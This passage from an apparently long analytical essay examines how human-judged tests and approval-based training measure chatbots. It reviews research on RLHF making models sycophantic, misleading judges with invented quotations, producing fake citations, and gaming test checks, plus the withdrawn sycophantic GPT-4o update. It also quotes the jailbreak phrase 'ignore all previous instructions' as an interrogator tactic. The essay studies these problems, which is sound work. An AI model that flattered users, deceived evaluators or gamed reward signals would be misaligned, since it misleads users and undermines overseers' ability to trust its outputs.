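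Proudfoot also has a more radical answer to the complaint that the test measures the judge. Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. She takes him to mean that intelligence is partly a matter of how people respond, as some philosophers think colour is. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. On her reading, a real computer likewise thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game. The judge's reaction is then part of what "intelligent" means, so measuring it is not a fault in the test.

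Even if that is right about "thinking", it doesn't carry over to capability. Whether a program sorts a list correctly doesn't depend on how intelligent it seems to an average interrogator. Proudfoot also wants judges to hold an ordinary conversation, whereas Dennett's argument is strongest when the judge is trying to catch the machine out. She writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Turing's test disallows the trick questions computer scientists use to expose chatbots, such as asking who was defenceless in "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless". This is the same kind of puzzle as Dennett's parade permit. Nor was she defending any current system, since she wrote in 2024 that no reported test had yet followed Turing's specifications.

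### Rapaport on being taken for intelligent

Rapaport agrees that the judge's response decides the matter, but he has a much lower opinion of the machines. He lists 18 abilities that an intelligent system should have, including making its own plans and caring about truth, and argues that current language models lack many of them. He still thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent, because people act on that judgment when they take the system's advice or keep it company.

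He compares the Turing test to a televised cooking contest. The winner is the chef whose dish those particular judges liked best that day, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everyone else loves. There is no independent standard of good cooking, and he thinks there is none for intelligence either.

Rapaport concedes a good deal to the critics when he says that finding a language model intelligent reveals more about us than about the model. His argument shows that convincing people has consequences, but not that it takes capability. His own experience suggests that it may not take much. When he searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, an AI-written summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. He was rather impressed until he found that the summary had combined two people with the same name.

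### Preference votes and the customer's choice

The cooking comparison suits chatbots as products better than it suits intelligence. People cook for others to eat, and developers build chatbots for others to use. If a restaurant's customers consistently prefer one dish, it would be odd to say that this shows only their own susceptibility. Likewise, if people who know what they want from a chatbot keep choosing one system's answers, that system does much of what it was built to do.

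This argument also covers presentation. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow while cooking, and a clear explanation of a mortgage is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts. Voters are right to reward these qualities, so style control may remove some real merit along with bias. Votes for length and headings are evidence of judge susceptibility only where those features don't help the user.

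The argument holds only if the choice is informed. People can judge a wedding toast by reading it, but most can't judge medical advice that way. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula can check that it works by trying it, but on a voting site they may vote before doing so, and the vote then records how useful each answer looked. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality the buyer may never learn, and car repairs are a standard example. Customer satisfaction is poor evidence of a garage's quality if customers can't tell whether the old part needed replacing.

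Users may still learn from one another. Rapaport says that people distrusted Wikipedia at first and came to rely on it after readers who knew the subjects found the articles generally sound. A chatbot could earn a deserved reputation in the same way, provided that some users can check its answers and the others can hear what they found. A vote cast by a stranger straight after reading two answers provides neither a check nor a way to share one, unless the stranger happens to know the subject.

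### Evidence that would count against this view

Neither Turing nor Dennett said that every capable machine would pass the Turing test, so a machine that fails it is no evidence against them. Stronger evidence against them would be a system that convinced well-prepared judges over several hours and then failed checked tasks in the same subjects the judges had asked about. It would be worse still for their view if a program as simple as ELIZA convinced such judges for that long. Dennett's argument also implies that a weak system's win rate will fall as judges get more time and ask harder questions. If the rate stayed the same, the judges would have to be basing their verdicts on something other than the answers to those questions.

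Researchers could test the case for preference votes more directly by asking people to vote between two answers, running the code or revealing which answer contained the error, and then asking the same people to vote again. Those who stuck with the flawed answer would show that they valued its presentation more than correctness, while any who switched would not have made the informed choice the argument relies on when they first voted.

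## The view that training on approval raises both capability and appeal

Critics of judged tests attribute a chatbot's success to the judges' susceptibility, and defenders attribute it to the chatbot's capability. A third view is that success usually reflects both. A judge's preference depends partly on how good an answer is and partly on how good it looks, so training a chatbot on such preferences should improve both.

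ELIZA is a poor guide to this process because the program did not adjust to what users liked. A modern chatbot has been adjusted this way many times, so it can become appealing without any programmer planning a trick.

### A model of the verdict

Suppose that a judge's verdict on an answer follows the formula

V = kq + ba + noise

where q is the quality of the work and a is its appeal, meaning features that please the judge without making the work better. The number k measures how well the judge sees quality, and b measures how far appeal sways the judge. The noise covers everything else, such as the judge's mood. If the critics' strongest claim were right, k would be zero. For a judge whom appeal could not sway at all, b would be zero.

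Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to one request, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest verdict. This procedure, called best-of-n sampling, is a simple stand-in for training. Assume that quality and appeal vary independently from answer to answer, each with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. Assume also that b is 0.5 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

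For a judge who sees quality clearly (k = 1), the standard deviation of the verdicts is √(1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.225. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying 1.766 by k and dividing by 1.225 gives the expected gain in quality, 1.44 standard deviations. Using b instead of k gives the expected gain in appeal, 0.72.

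If the task is too hard for the judge, k might be only 0.2. The standard deviation of the verdicts is then 0.735, and the same calculation gives a gain of 0.48 in quality and 1.20 in appeal. The judge favors appeal no more than before, since b is still 0.5, but the chatbot gains two and a half times as much appeal as quality.

The developer could not tell these cases apart by looking at the verdicts, because the winning answer scores 1.766 standard deviations above the average in both. Quality accounts for two thirds of that lead when k is 1 and about 7% of it when k is 0.2.

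This also affects rankings, because appeal may not help every chatbot equally. If one developer trains harder on approval than its rivals, or uses less discerning judges, its chatbot will have more appeal than theirs for the same quality of work.

Real training is more complicated than picking one answer in 16, but there is evidence for both parts of the model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large AI model as the judge and trained smaller models to imitate up to 300,000 of its preferences. When they used the smaller models to improve a chatbot's answers, the gains closely followed the pattern expected from using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. Their theory has no separate term for appeal, so the paper supports only the account of selection.

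Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied appeal in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They proved that selecting answers by score makes a feature more common if it tends to occur in the highest-scoring answers, whether or not anyone wanted it. They then used publicly available reward models, which predict people's preferences, to score replies to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and more truthful on the rest.

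### Why harder tasks make the problem worse

How well a judge can see quality depends on the task. Most people would notice that an omelette recipe had left out the eggs, but few would notice a gap in a long proof. A confident tone and tidy headings, though, are as easy to see in the proof as in the recipe. So as tasks get harder, k falls while b stays about the same, and b/k, the ratio of appeal gained to quality gained, rises.

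Progress can have the same effect even if the tasks don't change. Once a chatbot stops making obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain are the ones judges tend to miss. Judges who could easily rank the chatbots of a few years ago may be much worse at ranking newer ones.

Choosing from more answers is a poor remedy. With k at 0.2, picking the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 16 raises the gain in quality only to 0.88, while the gain in appeal reaches 2.2. A judge with k = 1 would get a larger gain in quality by picking the best of five.

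Quality never falls in this version of the model because quality and appeal are independent. But they can conflict. A shopper who wants a cheap television with a particular feature will be happier to hear that the shop has one, whether or not it does. If the correlation between quality and appeal is −0.5 and k is 0.2, choosing the highest-rated of 16 answers lowers quality by about 0.13 standard deviations. If k is 1 instead, quality still rises by 1.32 standard deviations. Approval is therefore most dangerous as a training signal when the pleasant answer is often wrong and the judge can't tell.

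### Over-optimisation of reward models

The reward models that stand in for people during training add errors of their own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a chatbot exploits those errors. They used one "gold standard" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As the chatbot's score from an imitator went up, its gold-standard score rose at first and then stalled or fell, an effect they called overoptimisation.

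They fitted a formula to the curve for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold-standard score, and d measures how far training has moved the chatbot's output from where it started. Specifically, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting point.

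Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A developer can detect this kind of failure by going back to the judges, because they like the over-optimised answers less. Meta found an example when it trained a chatbot partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can attach to replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version that gave these reactions the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test. Its helpfulness and safety scores slipped, though these came from other reward models. Pushing too hard for Love reactions could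 also produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which anyone reading a few replies would notice.

The more troublesome case is when people themselves approve of the answers more, but the answers are no better. Asking the judges again would then falsely reassure the developer.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this view on two tasks by comparing people's judgments of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct, before and after training. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every prepared test (34 on average).

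The team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the reading answers, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience to judge the programs. It had dismissed other recruits after a trial round for inaccuracy, carelessness or cheating, and it paid the judges more for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

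The reading model was trained twice from the same starting point, once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
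|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval went up in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the reading task with Arena votes, the share of correct answers fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false approvals is not due to a different set of questions. In the second row, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after the model's training, which is worse than chance.

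Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but the wrong answers had become harder to catch. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics supported the chosen answer. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test that the judge wrote. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a judge tried.

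Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than when the reward was approval. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than training in general, made the models more misleading.

These results come from two small models that are now old, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with seven billion parameters. The time limits also kept the judges' k low from the start, because nobody can read 4,000 words carefully in three minutes.

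### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. It cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

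They repeated the version of the experiment that used Arena votes, this time with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passage and let the chatbot reason before answering. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the passage, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward increased.

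*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. They say that popular training software often cuts text, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. That is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and did not mention these restrictions.

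The model of the verdict explains both results. A reward model that is not given the passage can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its k is close to zero and training can only increase appeal. When the passage is restored, k and correctness both rise. The critique therefore weakens the claim that normal training makes chatbots more misleading without making them better, but it is consistent with the claim that the result depends on what information the judge has.

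The critique also does not refute all of the original evidence. People approved more wrong answers after the flawed training, even though they could see the passage. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They did not rerun the programming experiment either. About 30% of its problem descriptions were missing some text, but they said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result.

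### Later evidence on approval and truth

Judges may change their verdicts once they learn how an answer worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people, who used a shopping assistant to look for products with a required feature. Half of them used a version trained on immediate approval from an AI model that stood in for human raters. This group rated the service 3.74 out of 5 on average after making their decision. The researchers then told buyers whether their item had the feature, and the average rating fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%.

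*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from much of the same team, shows how training changes such an assistant's replies. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When it had no information on whether the product had the feature, it claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of replies before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had not lost track of the facts to the same extent. Training had mostly made its claims depend less on the information it had.

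These figures are probably near the bad end of the range, because appeal and truth often conflict for a shop assistant trained to please. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a much smaller effect when they trained models to win over simulated customers. Real people preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 56.2% of comparisons, and the share of its descriptions that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. When the researchers trained the same model to write popular social media posts, the share containing disinformation fell.

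In the most recent study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared models before and after post-training (the stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant) on 900 questions in law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased the rate in the post-trained models but not generally in the others. A simple model judge that looked only at surface features of the citations preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

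An invented reference looks as scholarly as a real one until someone looks it up, so the verdict model would predict this result when judges don't check. However, Naboulsi never varied the reward, and points out that the models may have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply sources they didn't have. The study also did not find the pattern predicted in advance, that invention would increase most where the temptation was greatest.

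### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because it was too sycophantic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

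OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the verdict model, the mixture now gave more weight to appeal.

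Two kinds of evidence favoured the release. Results on the company's standard tests, which include mathematics, coding and chat performance, generally looked good. In a small user trial, measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences suggested that people liked the new model.

The warnings came from employees whose job is to talk to each new model before its release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the good test results over a few employees' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

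The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new training signal. If users favor flattery in their quick reactions, a model trained on those reactions will do well in a trial that counts them. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no figures for how much sycophancy had increased, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Its account nevertheless counts against a simple version of the critics' view. The model's results on mathematics and coding had apparently not declined, so users who approved of it were approving of a capable system that had also become better at pleasing them. The company said that it would add tests for sycophancy and would let behavioural problems block future releases even when the metrics were good.

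### The case that this training makes chatbots more useful

Developers can reply that these failures are side effects of a method that makes chatbots more useful. The rise from 49% to 72% in the repaired reading experiment is good evidence for this, because the answers were checked against an answer key. The reward model had learned from ordinary preference votes, with their known biases toward length, confidence and agreement, and training against it still produced many more correct answers.

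That experiment used one model and one task, and it doesn't show where the ability came from. The initial model was guessing, and the researchers thought this was partly because they had spent little effort preparing it. Llama 3.1 may already have been able to answer many of the questions, in which case preference training brought out an ability it had not been using. A chatbot that gives the right answer more often is more useful either way, but where the ability came from matters to anyone who takes a rise in approval as a sign that a system can do something new.

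The shopping experiment suggests that developers can keep the benefits of this training and avoid much of the harm by collecting ratings after the judge has seen the outcome. Liang and colleagues trained another version of the assistant on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing the simulated outcome of their purchase. Real people rated this version 3.69 immediately, almost the same as the version trained on immediate approval. After learning the outcome, they rated it 3.71, and the regret rate was 23% instead of 64%. It also did better on separate questions designed to catch made-up facts, averaging 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the model before either kind of training and 0.43 for the version trained on immediate approval.

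## Turing tests of language models, with ELIZA as the baseline

Jones and Bergen have included ELIZA in their Turing tests alongside language models since 2023. ELIZA's score roughly shows how well a machine can do without understanding. If language models did no better, the critics would have a strong case.

The early tests used the two-party form. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators on a public website judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games when it had its best prompt, compared with 22% for ELIZA, 20% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for real people. In a more controlled version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games and ELIZA again in 22%. They still judged real people to be human more often than GPT-4.

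### The three-party results

For their study published in 2026, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed each reply from a machine according to its length. A typical conversation contained about eight messages, half of them from the interrogator.

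Some of the language models received only a plain prompt, which told them they were about to take part in a Turing test and should try to convince the interrogator they were human. It also included recent news and other facts that participants would know, such as how much Prolific was paying for the study. The persona prompt added instructions to act like a young introvert who uses slang.

The table gives each machine's win rate in the 1,023 five-minute games and in a later set of 396 fifteen-minute games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the later games, so GPT-5 replaced it.

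| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

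Language models can convince interrogators that they are human far more often than ELIZA does, but in these tests they needed the persona to do it reliably. GPT-4.5 with the persona beat ELIZA's win rate by 50 percentage points. With the plain prompt, its lead was 13 points, which was not statistically significant in either group alone, and GPT-4o was slightly behind ELIZA.

### How many interrogators could have been guessing

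An attentive person seems to have little reason to choose ELIZA over a real human. The least flattering explanation is that ELIZA won only when interrogators weren't paying attention and picked a witness at random. Random guessers would pick ELIZA as the human half the time, so a win rate of 23% would mean that 46% of interrogators were guessing and the other 54% always identified ELIZA correctly.

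Suppose the same share guessed when they met GPT-4.5. Their guesses would account for 23 points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points must have come from the attentive 54%, which means that about 93% of them picked the model over the person. In general, if g is the share of interrogators who guess and x is the machine's win rate among the rest, its overall win rate is

w = g/2 + (1 − g)x

With g at 46%, x comes to about 61% for Llama 3.1 with the persona and 24% for GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt.

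Guessing alone cannot push w above 50%, however large g is. Inattention therefore makes GPT-4.5's result harder to explain, because if more interrogators were guessing, the other verdicts must have been more one-sided.

The assumption is harder to defend when we look at the groups separately. For the students, it implies that GPT-4.5 convinced 80% of the attentive interrogators, which is possible. For the online participants, ELIZA's 27% win rate implies that 55% were guessing. GPT-4.5 could then have won at most 73% of its games, by convincing everyone who wasn't guessing, but it won 76%. Sampling error could easily explain the three-point difference, or some of the people who chose ELIZA may not have been guessing.

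Comments from interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human suggest that some of them were not guessing. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another thought ELIZA was being sarcastic. They seem to have expected an AI system to be polite and helpful, which ELIZA was not. This differs from the ELIZA effect, since they did not credit the program with understanding them. If none of ELIZA's wins came from guessing, GPT-4.5's win rate among interrogators who were not guessing is the same as its overall win rate, 73%. The true figure is probably between 73% and 93%.

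A misleading cue can explain the win at either end of that range, but inattention can't. An interrogator who is sure that no AI would use slang will keep mistaking a machine that uses it for the human.

### What the interrogators asked and noticed

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, asking about a witness's day or job. In half the games they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Hardly anyone behaved like Turing's examiner, who kept pressing the witness about a line in a sonnet.

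Interrogators were most accurate when they used less popular approaches, either typing something strange, such as random letters, or trying a jailbreak, which is a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that attempts to override a model's prompt. (Joseph Weintraub had suggested typing gibberish to expose his own program in 1991.) Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of writing about what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. They also caution that the people who thought of jailbreaks may simply have been better interrogators.

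When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that one witness felt right. The most accurate verdicts tended to cite how a witness handled questions or something the witness didn't know. One interrogator wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know".

Age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots did not consistently predict accuracy, although in the 2023 test people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, did better. The students were more accurate than the online participants against every machine. They also asked more logic and maths questions, but this doesn't fully explain their accuracy, because they did better with almost every kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that it helped the students to be able to ask fellow students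 about the latest slang or where to eat lunch on campus.

### The persona prompt

The persona added 37 points to GPT-4.5's win rate. Marcus, who regards the persona as a trick, points out that ELIZA beat GPT-4o when GPT-4o had no persona. The margin was tiny, since ELIZA won 31 of 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. But even a tie makes it hard to treat the win rate as a measure of general capability, because GPT-4o can translate a letter or write a working program and ELIZA can't.

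The tie is less useful to Marcus as an argument about GPT-4.5's wins, because it shows only that a capable system can lose by sounding like an AI. We can't infer from it whether an incapable system could win 73% of its games by sounding like a student.

Jones and Bergen reply that every program follows somebody's instructions, including ELIZA, and that a developer could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. They add that a model with no instructions would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. These are good answers to the charge of cheating, but the plain prompt did give the models the game and the goal, and they still couldn't find a way to win. The researchers supplied one by writing the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

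Carrying out the instructions still takes ability. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama 3.1 won 56%, so a good deal depended on the model. ELIZA could not have used the prompt because it cannot follow written instructions. Jones and Bergen did not try giving it a new script full of slang, but a programmer could do so, and that would be a fair test of the critics' strongest claim. If this version won half its games, manner alone would be enough to pass.

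Jones and Bergen picked the persona after trying five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study, where it did best with GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1. Reporting the best results from those games would have exaggerated the models' success, but they registered their predictions and ran a new study, so a lucky choice shouldn't have inflated the 73%. The figure is still a best case for the machine, and the human witnesses had no comparable help. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

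*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) compares the prompts from the earlier two-party tests to Eugene Goostman's character. Those prompts told the model to be young and "kind of sassy", to admit that it didn't know much and to be "pretty bad at math". This is close to PARRY's finesse, except that the model may have to hide that it is quite good at maths.

### Fit with the judge's idea of a human

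Jones and Bergen interpret the Turing test as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence, because interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human. If both witnesses were people, one would usually fit that idea better than the other, and a machine can be the better fit in the same way. A witness can also win by seeming unlike the interrogator's idea of an AI, as ELIZA did when it seemed rude. On this interpretation, scores will change as people's expectations change, even if the machines stay the same.

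They also argue that a machine can't win through tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than at least half of the people it is compared with. But if interrogators choose whichever witness uses more slang, a machine only needs to use more slang than most people do.

People's idea of how an AI writes can also be out of date. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and one by a model. Both answers were always correct, and nobody had told the models to imitate people. Each participant made a single choice. The researchers measured sensitivity, which is zero if judges are guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two sources apart. Among participants who had to find the human's answer, sensitivity was 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5.

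The models' answers had become more like people's but were still easy to tell apart from them. A statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could identify the source 98% of the time for GPT-4 and about 93% of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were recognizable because they were longer than people's. GPT-5's answers were no longer unusually long, but human judges still treated length as a clue and made little use of the denser punctuation and lack of typos. When GPT-5 acted as the judge, its sensitivity was about 2.

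The participants judged single written answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would do if they could ask questions. It does show that judges can fail even when they have good evidence. The participants' explanations also only partly matched the features that predicted their choices, so the reasons that Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave may not fully explain their judgments either.

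### Judges who only read the conversation

Researchers have run displaced Turing tests, in which new judges read the transcripts of other people's games, to find out how much it helps judges to ask their own questions. *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports that these readers were less accurate than the original interrogators and did worse than chance. But the two groups came from different populations, which could have caused the difference in accuracy.

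In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the experiment with students from a single population. In two-party games, 111 of them acted as interrogators or human witnesses, and 50 others each read 50 transcripts. The interrogators were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This means that choosing the questions gave the interrogators little advantage over the readers. Questioning could still be useful, because the readers also saw the answers. The researchers suggest that the interrogators may not have known what to ask, or that the models may have been too good for ordinary questions to expose them. The success of jailbreaks and gibberish in the three-party games lends some support to the first explanation.

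The readers' verdicts also depended heavily on how the model wrote. When GPT-4o was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes, readers called it human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. A sarcastic, moody version of the same model scored 64%, and one with minimal instructions scored 30%. ELIZA scored only 12%, so the readers weren't simply accepting everything.

The team also ran an inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge. GPT-4o read the same transcripts and was right 49% of the time. It called 81% of the witnesses human, so it recognised nearly all the people but only a quarter of the machines. It judged the informal version of itself to be human 95% of the time. Like the human readers, it usually identified ELIZA as a machine.

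Newer models are better at identifying the machine. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76%. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, reached 89%. The conversations therefore contained plenty of evidence about which witness was the machine, and the interrogators had missed or misread much of it.

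The persona misled the model judges too. Opus's accuracy fell from 96% without the persona to 59% with it, while the interrogators' fell from 69% to 40%. Opus's drop suggests that the persona doesn't work only by appealing to human sentiment. GPTZero was largely unaffected by the persona, but it caught ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 caught it every time. GPTZero seems to be good at detecting language models but much worse at detecting machines in general.

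Opus and GPT-5.5 may have had an unfair advantage because they are newer than the witnesses they judged and may have seen those models' writing during training. The transcripts have also been public since April 2025. Chatbot judges have done much worse in other set-ups. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbot judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

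### Longer games and stricter comparisons

The 15-minute games partly address Marcus's objection to short tests. Interrogators could not end these games early, and they exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the earlier games. The two persona models still won at least half their games.

If Dennett is right, weak systems should do worse in the longer games. Among the online participants, ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% in the short games to 17% in the long ones, and Llama 3.1's fell from 65% to 56%. Both drops are what he would expect, although either could be due to chance. GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76%, but the model changed as well as the time limit. Nobody has yet run these tests for an hour or more, or with expert interrogators, and Jones and Bergen agree that either change might make a difference.

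Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result when they removed the time limit. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, 37 interrogators each questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. All but one identified the machine. The team also ran Turing's man-and-woman game with 37 other interrogators, and only 16 correctly said which player was which. Interrogators were wrong in 3% of the games with the machine and 57% of the man-and-woman games, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly by Turing's criterion.

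The researchers' own data only weakly support their suggestion that short time limits may explain why other models have passed. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and games with the machine averaged about 14 minutes, slightly less than Jones and Bergen's longer games. The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and its prompt called for formal language with frequent grammatical errors. In *Judging the Judges*, excessive formality was one reason people gave for deciding that a witness was a machine.

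Another way to make the test stricter is to use interrogators who know the person being imitated. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot to imitate one member of their team, using ten years of that person's private messages. They then asked 20 of the person's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The conversations had set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogators couldn't identify the person by asking about shared memories.

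The friends who served as judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the chatbot competed against a friend who was also imitating that person, and the judges chose the chatbot seven times. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. If a larger study found the same results, they would be hard to explain by stereotypes about slang or polite machines, because the judges knew the person they were looking for. The experiment also included no deliberately weak opponent, such as ELIZA, to test whether the judges could detect one.

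## What sways people who rate written answers

People who rate written answers, like people trying to spot a machine, may respond to obvious features such as an answer's length or confident tone. Experiments can test one feature at a time. Records of past votes cover many more people, but winning answers may share a feature only because better answers tend to have it.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

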